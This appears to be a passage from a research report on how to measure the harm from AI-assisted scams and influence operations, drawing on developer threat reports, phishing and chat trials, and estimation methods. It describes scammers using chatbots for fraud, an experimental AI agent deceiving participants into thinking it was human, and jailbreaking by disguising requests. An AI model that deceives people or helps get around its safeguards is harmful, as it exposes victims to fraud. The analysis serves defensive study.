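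OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam, "Date Bait", that moved people from a public platform to a private one. The network behind it very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted Indonesian men. It used ChatGPT to write social media ads for a fake dating club, aimed at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men on to Telegram, where they received both automated replies and messages from human scammers using ChatGPT. A "mentor" then pressed each man to pay for a series of tasks. The network's daily reports listed a "kill" value for each target, which was the amount the network hoped to take from him at the end.

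OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a second network, probably based in or near Poipet, Cambodia. The network ran investment, romance, gambling and fake-police scams at the same time, and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for WhatsApp and Telegram. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, but doesn't say what the lead was. Their records would complement each other, but the two companies haven't published a joint count of the people the network reached.

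| | Date Bait | Poipet network |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | Perhaps hundreds at a time | Perhaps hundreds |
| Money taken | Perhaps thousands of dollars a day | Total unknown; some victims may have lost thousands |
| Main evidence | What the scammers typed into ChatGPT | What the scammers typed into ChatGPT |

OpenAI could not verify any of these figures, and they would be imprecise even if the scammers told the truth. OpenAI also thinks Date Bait was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. If "hundreds" means 200 to 900 victims and "thousands" of dollars a day means $2,000 to $9,000, the average victim lost between $67 and $1,350. The February report also contains a conversion error. It lists one demand for 20.5 million rupiah as $12,000, but that was worth about $1,200 at 2026 exchange rates.

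The credibility of the scammers' claims depends on the type of document. A gang that pays staff based on its accounts has a reason to keep them accurate, but a worker reporting to a boss has a reason to exaggerate. Date Bait's members used ChatGPT for both kinds of document, and OpenAI had only the text they chose to paste in.

Other companies have the missing numbers. The advertising platform has data on how many men saw the ads, and banks and payment wallets have records of the transfers. The scammers may have had better measurements than anyone investigating them, because they gave targets tracking links and promo codes that could show which ad brought in which victim.

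### When the developer can read both sides of a private chat

Scammers who use a chatbot to translate a conversation have to paste in the victim's replies as well as their own messages, so the developer receives text that the messaging company may not have. In "False Witness", another case in OpenAI's February report, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money that people had lost to earlier scams. They most commonly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets on private messaging apps.

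If Mark's operator did this with Carol's messages, OpenAI would hold a copy of both sides of a WhatsApp chat that WhatsApp itself could not read. Anthropic had a similar view of a Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic and used Claude to translate replies in real time while trying to recruit informants in Syria.

The conversations that scammers paste into a model are probably the best evidence any company has about how scammers win trust. A developer could use them to count how many targets stop replying, how long the others take to pay, and how often a target asks whether the other person is real. The records would be incomplete, because a scammer who writes the target's language doesn't need to paste in every reply. The victims never agreed to share their messages with an AI company, which is a good reason to publish counts instead of conversations. So far, developers' threat reports contain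 selected examples and rough totals, but none of these counts.

The FBI and at least one of the law firms that the False Witness scammers impersonated have issued public warnings about the scam. These warnings independently confirm that the scam existed, but they don't show how many people paid.

### The Breakout Scale

Influence operations leave no payments to count, so both companies use the Breakout Scale to rate how far each one spread. Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, published the scale in 2020. "Breakout" means that content has spread from the operation's own accounts to real communities.

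| Category | What has happened |
|---|---|
| One | Content stays on one platform, with no breakout |
| Two | Content is on several platforms with no breakout, or breaks out on one |
| Three | Content breaks out on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media pick it up |
| Five | Politicians or celebrities amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

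OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns that likely originated in China. One blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices, and the other attacked American tariffs. Most of the posts got little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the bottom of the scale. CyberScoop, however, reported the scores as 1 and 2. The data-centre campaign posted on several platforms, which would be enough for Category Two even without any engagement.

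In October 2024 OpenAI put the Russian operation "Stop News" in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign interference online, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had used technical flaws to add their material to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

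That correction was possible because the British websites were public. Outsiders could not have checked a claim about a closed Telegram group in the same way.

Even for public posts, a category leaves out a lot. Views per video on Stop News's TikTok channel ranged from 87 to 63,300. Categories are also only ranks, so analysts can't add them together or treat Category Four as twice Category Two.

### The operation that reached Category Five

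On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had stopped a Russian operation it called "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it called "Bogus Bylines". According to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, the first time it had reported disrupting an operation at that level.

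Dark Clark operated in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Its operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima in the name of the local education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), matching stories then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some quoted a Polish member of the European Parliament. A politician's reaction is the kind of evidence Category Five requires. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) reports that the group also released a fake recording about La Paz's water supply during protests in Bolivia, which the government had to deny.

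AI seems to have played a modest part in this success. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. They did use it to produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings. But much of the work published by their front organisation, a supposed research centre, came from local employees who apparently didn't know they worked for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports these details in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, and quotes OpenAI's view that both operations resembled those of the "pre-AI age", with some of the work made easier.

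A Category Five rating therefore describes how far an operation's content spread, not how much AI contributed. Dark Clark might have received the same rating without ChatGPT.

The operators also exaggerated in their reports, taking credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI warns against accepting their claims of impact at face value. A scam worker's report of the day's takings deserves similar caution. OpenAI could check the Peruvian story because newspapers had printed it, but it had no comparable way to check a payment in Date Bait.

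Another weakness of the scale is that an article in a real publication counts as breakout even if hardly anybody reads it. The operators of Bogus Bylines placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists, and OpenAI rated the operation Category Four. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but Johnson reports that the stories often drew few comments or reactions.

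### Why the scale says little about private chats

The scale measures public pick-up, which a successful private deception may not have. One of Anthropic's nine cases involved an operation linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group. The operators used a Claude-based AI agent to study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, and then to impersonate the activist in conversations with the activist's contacts. The impersonating accounts sent one fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know that AI was involved.

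Anthropic rated the operation Category Two, in line with its limited public spread, and Carol's case would be Category One. The operation's rating would have been the same no matter how many contacts believed the messages. The scale doesn't measure what matters here: how many people replied, what they revealed and whether it put them in danger.

Closed groups distort the rating in a different way. A rumour could pass through ten thousand family chats unseen by outsiders, then reach Category Four on the day a newspaper debunked it. The category would change because journalists had noticed the rumour, even though it had already spread widely.

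Anthropic's ratings of the nine cases may also be inconsistent. One operation it rated Category Three made fake news videos for rural Bangladesh, although the company found no evidence that they had reached anyone beyond the accounts that carried them. By the scale's definitions, that would be Category Two, the rating Anthropic gave to a French advertising agency whose roughly 70 fake news sites attracted no real readers.

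### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic's investigators also try to assess uplift by looking at an operation's speed, scale and depth. These traits resemble the earlier distinction between more attacks, more effective attacks and better targets, but they describe how the operator worked and don't measure the harm that followed.

Even a thousandfold rise in output adds almost no harm if hardly anyone reads the results. One person in Bangladesh wrote a program that asked Claude for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. It generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, equivalent to about 100 runs. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Few individuals or small firms could have written so much without AI, so AI greatly increased their output.

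Detailed knowledge of a target could matter more in a private channel. The People's Mojahedin operation analysed about 51,900 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Such profiles could well make a message more persuasive, but Anthropic could not compare the replies with those a human impostor would have got.

In the influence cases, Anthropic's investigators judged that, without AI, some of the work would have required a whole office or a team of editors. Such judgments are reasonable for labour, because people know roughly how long it takes to write an article. They are weaker for persuasion, because measuring AI's effect there requires controlled trials that compare messages written with and without it.

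Posts that AI wrote in a single batch provide the strongest evidence on what drives reach. OpenAI's February report notes that some posts in an operation called "Fish Food" got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seems to explain much of the difference. Since AI wrote all of the posts, its use can't explain the gap, though it might have raised or lowered average views. Anthropic likewise found the widest real audiences where state media already had listeners. In its Category Four case in the Central African Republic, the operation broadcast daily on an FM radio station created years before the operators had Claude.

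### What the reports leave out

The reports omit the total number of misuse cases that developers find. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, or one a month, but this counts only the operations OpenAI chose to describe. OpenAI gives no equivalent figure for scams. Counting banned accounts would not provide the total, because one person can use many accounts. The operator in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts, so a ban on this one person could appear in a table as 29 bans.

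The reports also give no detection rate. Anthropic's dataset of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse can show changes among the accounts it catches. But as with WhatsApp's bans, a rise in one kind of misuse, such as the use of automated agents, could reflect better detection. Calculating a rate of misuse would also require knowing how many similar accounts Anthropic missed and how many customers it had in all.

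A developer also cannot see what its users do elsewhere. Stop News's operators had ChatGPT write prompts for another company's video generator, and OpenAI could not confirm which one they used. Another user, associated with Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the organisation's own machines. OpenAI learned about this wider effort only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the reports. Refusing a request or banning an account therefore does not necessarily prevent harm.

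Overcounting is also possible, because one operation can appear in two companies' reports. Anthropic found its Kenyan operator after OpenAI passed on a warning about someone who had returned to its platform after a ban. Anthropic also linked its Central African case to Politology, a Russian influence network that Lautman says paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. Adding up the companies' cases would count some actors twice and miss those who used neither service.

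*Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, a January 2025 report by Google's threat intelligence team, instead examines how hackers and influence operators the team already tracked were using Gemini. Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of the use by influence operators. This share has a known denominator, but it includes only use by groups Google already knew about. It leaves out unknown romance scammers, for example, and a country whose groups Google tracks closely will look more active than one whose groups it has missed.

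Outsiders can check published posts, as VIGINUM did, but not the private logs behind them. This limit matters most when the company has an interest in the subject. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI needs money for data centres, so it is not neutral when it reports on propaganda against them. CyberScoop adds that OpenAI did not claim foreign propaganda was driving American opposition to data centres, which counts in the company's favour.

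### Why developers publish so little

Some of the gaps exist because developers can't get the information. Anthropic says its visibility ends once an operation is live, and OpenAI says its scam evidence is too fragmentary to compare cases reliably. Developers also have to protect the conversations of innocent users, including people whose messages a scammer has pasted in.

There is also good evidence that misusers read the reports. VIGINUM found that Stop News's use of AI-made images "has fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta published their findings about it. The operators of the data-centre campaign studied how Facebook detects fake accounts and planned backup accounts in case of bans. Describing a detector in detail could therefore help people avoid it. These reactions also make trends harder to interpret, because a fall in AI images after a report may only mean that operators switched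 to text or to another company's generator.

These are strong reasons to keep detection methods secret, but they don't explain the lack of basic totals. Every six months, a developer could publish how many scam networks it investigated, how many accounts it banned for fraud and what share of cases began with outside tips. These figures wouldn't show scammers how to avoid detection. Measuring a detection rate would take more work. The developer could let an outside team run a hundred accounts that imitate known scams, without real victims, and count how many the developer's staff caught. The result would apply only to scams like the imitations, but the test would provide the first known total of scam accounts to compare with the number banned.

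### Could developers count misuse across a whole service?

Anthropic already has a tool that might help. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in 2024 under the name Clio. It summarises how people use Claude without requiring staff to read individual conversations:

1. A model reads each conversation in a random sample and writes a short summary, leaving out names and other identifying details.
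2. Software groups summaries that are close in meaning, much as a tipline groups different wordings of a rumour.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, and the system discards groups with too few conversations or users.
4. A model checks the descriptions for private information. Analysts see the descriptions that pass and the size of each group.

Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew. That is accurate enough to estimate, for example, what share of conversations involve translating personal messages. Threat reports lack such estimates, which could serve as denominators for rates of misuse.

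Scams themselves are harder to detect because the third step removes small groups to protect privacy. If one conversation in 25,000 belonged to a scam, a sample of a million would contain 40, spread across several languages and types of fraud. Most would either be in groups too small to keep or be grouped with many innocent conversations under a label such as "translating romantic messages".

A developer could get around this by sampling more heavily where scams are likely. Suppose Clio classifies 2% of 100 million conversations, or two million, as translating personal messages. Reviewers examine a random 20,000 of these and judge 40 to be part of a scam. That rate of 0.2% implies about 4,000 scam conversations among the two million, with a sampling range of roughly 2,800 to 5,200.

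Unlike a list of bans, this estimate would include users the developer had never suspected. However, a person or a model would have to examine private conversations in detail, and the judgments would need to be very accurate. If reviewers mistook one innocent conversation in 1,000 for a scam, about 20 of the 40 would be errors. Checking an account's other conversations could reduce these errors, since a scammer who sends the same good-morning message to forty people is easier to recognise than one who sends it once.

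## How much does AI add to a deceiver's results?

Uplift is the difference AI makes to a deceiver's results, so measuring it requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI. Nobody can rerun Carol's seven weeks with an operator who has only a phrasebook, so researchers need another comparison. They can randomly assign people to receive AI-made or human-made deception, follow a real operation before and after it adopts AI, or test how much help a model gives. Developers judge uplift by reading a misuser's logs, without a comparison of this kind.

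### Phishing emails

Most trials use phishing, in which a message tricks the recipient into opening a link or giving up data. Researchers can send thousands of such emails and count the clicks.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues randomly split 101 people into four groups. The participants, recruited mainly through universities, expected targeted marketing emails.

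| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, then checked by a person | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the difference between AI and the experts has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way, so the results are weak evidence for the usual summary that AI matched the experts. The emails also differed in how personalised they were. The experts wrote one invitation to join a research project and sent it to their whole group, while the AI looked up each person and wrote about that person's own work. This personalisation may have made up for weaker writing.

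The gap between these emails and the ordinary scam email is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the experts achieved it without AI. A journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same 101 people and the same click rates, so it is not newer evidence.

A much larger experiment helps separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of whether a person or a model wrote the email. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 staff of a German university as part of its security training. Small open-weight models wrote a message to each person based on web search results about them. For comparison, a researcher with phishing expertise wrote 100 personalised emails, spending seven minutes on each.

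| Email | Sent | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a human | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 2,166 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but this is probably an overestimate. They could personalise emails only for people with information about them online, whereas most of the generic emails went to people without any. But 600 people with information online got a generic email. Their click rates averaged about 4.9% for the human-written version and 6.8% for the AI-written one. Compared with these rates, AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. The gain is still substantial, and better models would probably increase it.

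The human's emails were more than twice as effective as the AI's, so using AI can make an attempt more or less likely to succeed, depending on what the deceiver would otherwise have sent.

Neither experiment focused on older people, a group that loses a lot of money to fraud. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Each person received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. One of them, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

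This trial included no human-written emails, so it shows that older people are vulnerable to AI-written phishing but not how much AI adds. Perhaps 11% would have clicked on ordinary scam emails too, or perhaps only 3%. Older people also aren't necessarily harder to fool than the university recruits, 54% of whom clicked. The older volunteers got general offers, such as a free coffee, instead of messages about their own work, and they knew they were in a study about emails.

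### A week of conversation on WhatsApp

A phishing email has one chance to work, whereas Mark wrote to Carol every day for seven weeks. Gressel and colleagues ran the closest trial to her case alongside their interviews with scam insiders. Twenty-two people, mostly from a university community, each chatted with two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each partner for seven days. They knew the study was about how people form relationships online, but not that one partner was an AI agent. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks.

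On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten participants (46%) and the human persuaded four (18%). Participants also reported more trust in the AI and sent it 70–80% of their messages.

That result is striking, but there are several reasons not to read it as a measure of uplift. One is that the sample was small. Because everyone met both partners, the strength of the evidence depends on how many people said yes to only one of them. If the four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it would arise about 18% of the time. The requests also differed, with the AI recommending a productivity app and the human a puzzle app.

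The human partners were not scammers either. They had six hours of training and took part as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice, and that those in forced labour are desperate to succeed. The 18% is therefore probably lower than a scam centre would achieve, which makes the AI's advantage look larger than it is.

The trial is better evidence that an AI can keep up a false friendship for a week. Some participants became suspicious, but nearly all eventually decided their partner was human. When the agent forgot a participant's name, apologizing for being forgetful was enough to maintain the deception.

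Mark's operator is a person using AI, and neither partner worked that way. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, but none described an operation that had fully automated the trust-building stage. To measure how much AI adds to scam centres' results today, a trial would need to compare trained operators who have a language model with equally trained operators who don't.

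### Scam calls

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 4,100 American adults. Each participant heard a recording of a scam call or read a transcript, then said whether they would do what the caller asked. Some recordings used AI voices and others used human voices. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply, compared with 36% when the caller posed as a relative in distress.

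The best AI voices were about as persuasive as human ones, so replacing a human caller with AI would do little to make a call more successful. The story seems to have mattered more. A human voice asking for a donation got 32.6%, not far below the cloned voice of a sister in trouble.

These percentages are not success rates, because they include people who were unsure, and people risk nothing by saying yes in a survey. The true rate could still be higher for some calls, because a participant who imagines having a sister in trouble is under much less pressure than a woman who hears her own sister crying. Ratings of emails have a similar weakness. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written phishing emails less suspicious than real ones, but people rating emails for a survey pay more attention than people clearing an inbox.

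Other researchers have let AI callers hold live conversations. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes one such system, ViKing, which obtained sensitive information from people at "substantial rates" in controlled experiments. As with the older adults, we can't tell from the AI callers' success rate alone whether human callers would have done worse.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

Trials can't reproduce the budgets and habits of a real operation. But when an operation changes its methods in public view, researchers can compare its results before and after. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Generative propaganda* for DC Weekly, a supposed American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation.

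Until September 2023 the site mostly copied other outlets' articles almost word for word. On 20 September it began publishing rewritten versions. The researchers could date the change because the copied wording disappeared and one of that day's articles still contained a notice that an OpenAI model had generated it. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

| Outcome | After the switch |
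|---|---|
| Articles per day | 2.4 times as many |
| Topic diversity index | Up from 0.29 to 0.45 |
| Persuasiveness of articles | No significant change |
| Credibility of the site | No significant change |

Wack and colleagues chose a cautious baseline for the output figure. Production had fallen sharply in the two months before the site switched to AI, so they compared the AI period with the busier months before that. They still cannot rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, changed at the site at the same time.

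The index is weaker evidence of a wider range of topics than it appears. The researchers calculated how many topics each article mixed and averaged the results, and that average could rise even if the site as a whole covered no more subjects than before. The change in sources is more convincing. Before the switch, the operators relied on a few highly partisan outlets whose articles already had the slant they wanted. Afterwards, they could take a mainstream or Russian report and have the model translate it or add the slant.

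To test persuasiveness, researchers had 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten the site published before its switch to AI and ten from after it. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claim. The older ones did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The AI articles were therefore about as persuasive as those that human journalists had written for an audience they knew well.

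The site used to steal its articles, which took almost no work, so AI can't have saved its operators much writing. It may have helped them more in choosing what to publish. Leaked notes show that a model also scored articles for importance, presumably for this purpose.

Most of the site's content was written by AI and served to make the site look like a real newspaper. The damage came from over a dozen carefully invented stories, including a claim, repeated by tens of thousands of people on social media, that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. The AI-written content could have helped such stories only by making the site more believable or easier to find, and readers in the survey found the site no more credible than before.

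The same design would be hard to use on a private scam. DC Weekly published everything it made and accidentally revealed when it adopted AI, but outsiders don't see the messages Mark's operator sends or know when he started using a model.

### What a test of the model alone misses

Mai and colleagues graded the help that models gave with fraud, without using human subjects. Across 20,088 evaluations, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2 out of 6 for actionability, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. They conclude that the information text models supply provides "relatively minimal uplift" unless someone makes an extensive effort to get around the safeguards.

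A low score can mean that a model couldn't answer or that it refused to. Refusals clearly affected the scores, because disguising the requests as innocent ones raised the average by 0.86 points. Newer and larger models did not consistently score higher, which also suggests that the results depend partly on safety training. The test covered models from 2025 or earlier.

Mai and colleagues also graded whether each answer went beyond what a web search would provide, and 67.5% did not. But this baseline came from experts' judgment, not from a test of how far people got with a search engine and no AI.

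The larger problem is that Mark's operator isn't short of information. He already has a script and knows how the scam works. What he needs from a model is labour, and a test of information misses most of that:

- **Translation.** Turning "How did your appointment go?" into natural English reveals nothing about fraud, but it lets him talk to a woman whose language he doesn't speak.
- **Volume.** A grade for one answer is the same whether he needs that answer once or ten thousand times.
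- **Persistence.** Each test had 12 fixed questions. A romance scam needs a suitable reply every morning for weeks, including on days when the operator is tired or busy with someone else.

A model could therefore score badly on this test and still be very useful to a scammer. The finding of minimal uplift is reasonable for someone who wants to learn to commit fraud, but it should not be extended to someone who already does and wants to do more of it.

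### What carries over to private channels

No ethics board would let researchers court a lonely widow for seven weeks and then ask for £11,000. The compromises they make instead affect the results, often in a predictable direction:

| Feature of the trials | Effect on the measured success rate | Effect on the measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| People know they are in a study or expect phishing | Too low | Difference probably too small |
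| Researchers ask for a click or an app, not savings | Too high as a guide to losses | Unclear |
| Participants have to keep chatting | Too high | Too low if AI is better at keeping people interested |
| The conversation lasts a week | Unclear | Unclear |
| Participants are students and university staff | Probably too low | Unclear |
| The human partners are not real scammers | No effect on the AI's rate | Too high |
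| The models are old | Too low | Too low |

How much a warning distorts measured uplift depends on whether uplift is expressed as a ratio or a difference. If a warning halves every click rate, researchers will measure 10% for AI-written messages and 5% for human-written ones when the true rates are 20% and 10%. The ratio is still two, but the measured difference is five percentage points instead of ten. Ratios are therefore safer than differences to apply to people who haven't been warned, as long as the warning reduces clicks on both kinds of message by the same proportion.

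Duration is the hardest factor to correct for, because a one-week trial can't show whether an AI agent or a human operator would stay more effective over seven weeks. Over the longer period, the agent has more chances to contradict itself or forget what a target has said, but a human operator gets bored, changes shifts and confuses one target with another.

Some of AI's advantages in email matter less in an encrypted chat. Heiding and Lermen note that AI can make every phishing email different, which defeats filters that look for known wording. WhatsApp's servers can't read the wording, so varying it helps a scammer less there. Automated research also helps less once a conversation has started, because Carol tells Mark about her life herself. In the German experiment, more background didn't help. People with the most information online clicked on 6.3% of AI-personalised emails, compared with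 12.7% for those with the least, partly because the model's messages strayed from the facts it had found.

Skill at conversation probably matters more in private channels than in email, but there is much less evidence about it, and that evidence comes mainly from 22 people.

### More convincing messages, or just more of them?

The German experiment can illustrate the difference between more effective attempts (uplift per attempt) and more attempts (uplift through volume). Suppose that an attacker has the addresses of the 3,310 people who received AI-personalised emails. Using the measured click rates, the attacker could expect roughly these results:

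| Campaign | Emails | Clicks | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI personalises every email | 3,310 | 330 | About $100 |
| A human writes one generic email | 3,310 | 160 | Very little |
| An expert personalises emails for 12 hours | 100 | 24 | 12 hours |
| An expert personalises every email | 3,310 | 800 | About 390 hours |

An attacker who would otherwise have sent the generic email gains 170 clicks by using AI. The number of emails is the same, so the whole gain is uplift per attempt. AI gets about 306 more clicks than an expert who stops after 12 hours. That gain comes entirely from volume, because each AI email is less than half as effective as the expert's. AI gets 470 fewer clicks than an expert who writes to everybody.

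Trials can measure the success of an attempt, but they can't determine how many attempts criminals would make, because the researchers set that number. In the real world, the number depends on how criminals use the time AI saves them. Mark's operator could court eighty people instead of forty, spend longer on each of the forty, or work fewer hours.

Volume is just as hard to observe from outside, because failed attempts leave so little trace. Carol's phone would look the same whether the scammer was courting forty people or eighty. Even if WhatsApp had identified his account as a scammer's and counted the people he writes to, it would also need to know when he began using AI.

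Even a correct count of attempts would not measure harm directly. Scammers already look for people who are lonely and have savings, so the next forty targets may be less promising than the first forty. In political deception, later messages could instead be more effective than earlier ones. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the "illusory truth effect", in which people become more inclined to believe a claim the more often they meet it. A tenth version of the same rumour might then add to the effect of the other nine, which an experiment with a single message would miss.

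The best evidence on volume would probably come from computers seized in scam centres. Gressel and colleagues heard of small pilots in which one worker used a model to answer several targets at once. Researchers could compare the number of active conversations per worker, and the number of targets who paid, before and after such a pilot began.

### Should AI be compared with cheap labour?

Under the marginal-risk argument, AI is responsible only for what it adds to the tools and labour that deceivers already have. Scam centres already had scripts, translation software and workers who can't leave. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in interviews that trafficked labour is still cheaper than paying for a model to run the conversations. Without AI, these centres would operate less conveniently, but they would probably still take money from most of their victims.

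The main reply is that cheaper labour is itself a form of uplift, because it makes attacks worthwhile that would previously have lost money. The economic model in the 2024 phishing study shows how this works. It assumes that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, averaging $136. At a click rate of 54%, an email is then worth about

0.54 × 0.0235 × $136 = $1.73

whether a person or a model writes it. The study allows 30 minutes of work for each expert email and one minute for each AI email, plus small fixed costs. The cost of sending one then depends on the wage:

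| Hourly wage | Cost of an expert email | Cost of an AI email |
|---|---|---|
| $34.55 (US average) | $17.29 | $0.63 |
| $5.47 (Russian average) | $2.75 | $0.14 |
| $1 (invented) | $0.51 | $0.07 |

At American or Russian wages, the expert's email costs more than it brings in, so nobody working for profit would send it. The AI's email is profitable at every wage in the table. For attackers who would have to pay American or Russian wages, the entire campaign therefore counts as uplift from AI, even though AI made no email more convincing. At $1 an hour, the expert's email is already profitable, so a gang paying that wage would run the campaign anyway, and AI would mainly raise its profits.

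The inputs are rough. The 2.35% figure comes from legitimate marketing, and the model leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money. But the argument depends only on the difference in cost being large, and here it is at least sevenfold.

The voice study shows the same disagreement. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main risk of AI calls comes from the economics of automation, not from unusual persuasiveness. They calculate that human callers lose money at American wages, while several AI models make a small profit. That is a good reason to worry about new entrants in rich countries, but because a compound in Myanmar doesn't pay American wages, the calculation is much less relevant there.

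The marginal-risk argument is strongest for large scam centres and weakest for people who could never have afforded a staff. Even for them, a saving does harm only if it leads to more or better attempts at deception. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes the Russian operation that targeted the 2016 American election, in which 400 people produced almost 1,000 items a week at its peak. A model could write that much text very cheaply. But researchers still debate the operation's impact, and doing the same work with fewer people would not by itself have changed any more votes.

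AI's uplift can also grow because cheap labour becomes scarcer. Gressel and colleagues expect that as governments raid the compounds, AI may become the only way to keep scams running at the same scale. Suppose a network steals $100 million a year with AI and would steal $90 million without it, so the uplift is $10 million. If raids then free most of its workers and AI takes over their conversations, the network might still steal $100 million, but without AI it could steal only $30 million. The uplift would then be $70 million, although the models are no better and the victims have lost no more than before.

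## Can partial sources be combined into one estimate?

Analysts can estimate a total by combining sources that each hold part of the answer, since no single source records how many people scammers deceived, how many of the scams used AI and how much difference the AI made. They can use the overlap between two lists of victims to roughly estimate how many victims are on neither. A formula from epidemiology converts AI's share of operations into its share of the harm. Bayesian methods combine all the evidence in one model, including how wrong each source might be.

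### Estimating the cases on no list

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them and checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. This is capture-recapture, and it works in the same way with lists of people. Suppose a tipline has 400 scam victims on record, a file of bank complaints has 300, and 30 people are on both. The tipline reached 30 of the 300 people who complained to a bank, or 10%. If it reached 10% of all victims, its 400 cases imply 4,000 victims:

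estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both

The lists contain only 670 different people, so the other 3,330 are inferred from the overlap of 30 people. The 95% range for the total, accounting for chance alone, is roughly 2,900 to 5,600.

The method assumes that being on one list makes a victim neither more nor less likely to be on the other. That is doubtful, because somebody confident enough to contact a tipline is probably also more willing to call the bank. In this invented population, the three counts are the same as before:

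| | Victims | On the tipline | In bank complaints | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outspoken victims | 500 | 200 | 60 | 24 |
| Reluctant victims | 8,000 | 200 | 240 | 6 |
| Total | 8,500 | 400 | 300 | 30 |

The formula still gives 4,000, less than half the true number. Most of the people on both lists are outspoken victims, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

Victims who would never contact either organisation are a worse problem. Adding 10,000 people as secretive as Carol to the table would not change any count on the lists, so the estimate would stay at 4,000.

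Referrals can also distort the overlap. If the bank sent 30 more of its complainants to the tipline, the overlap would double to 60 and the estimate would fall to 2,150. *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* (Jones, Welton and colleagues, 2015) tested its estimates of the number of people injecting drugs in Bristol for this effect, and warned that naive use of the method can be highly misleading.

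Too little overlap is also a problem. No user in Shahi and Hale's Indian data had sent claims to more than one tipline, so the formula would divide by zero. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (2019) notes that the counts alone may not be enough to tell why two lists share no cases.

With three or more lists, analysts can estimate some of the links between them. The British government used six lists containing 2,744 victims of modern slavery to estimate that the country had 10,000 to 13,000. Silverman, who produced this estimate, re-examined it in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019). A small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers, and other ways of choosing a model could have led to one of those.

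### A worked attempt: ransomware in the Netherlands

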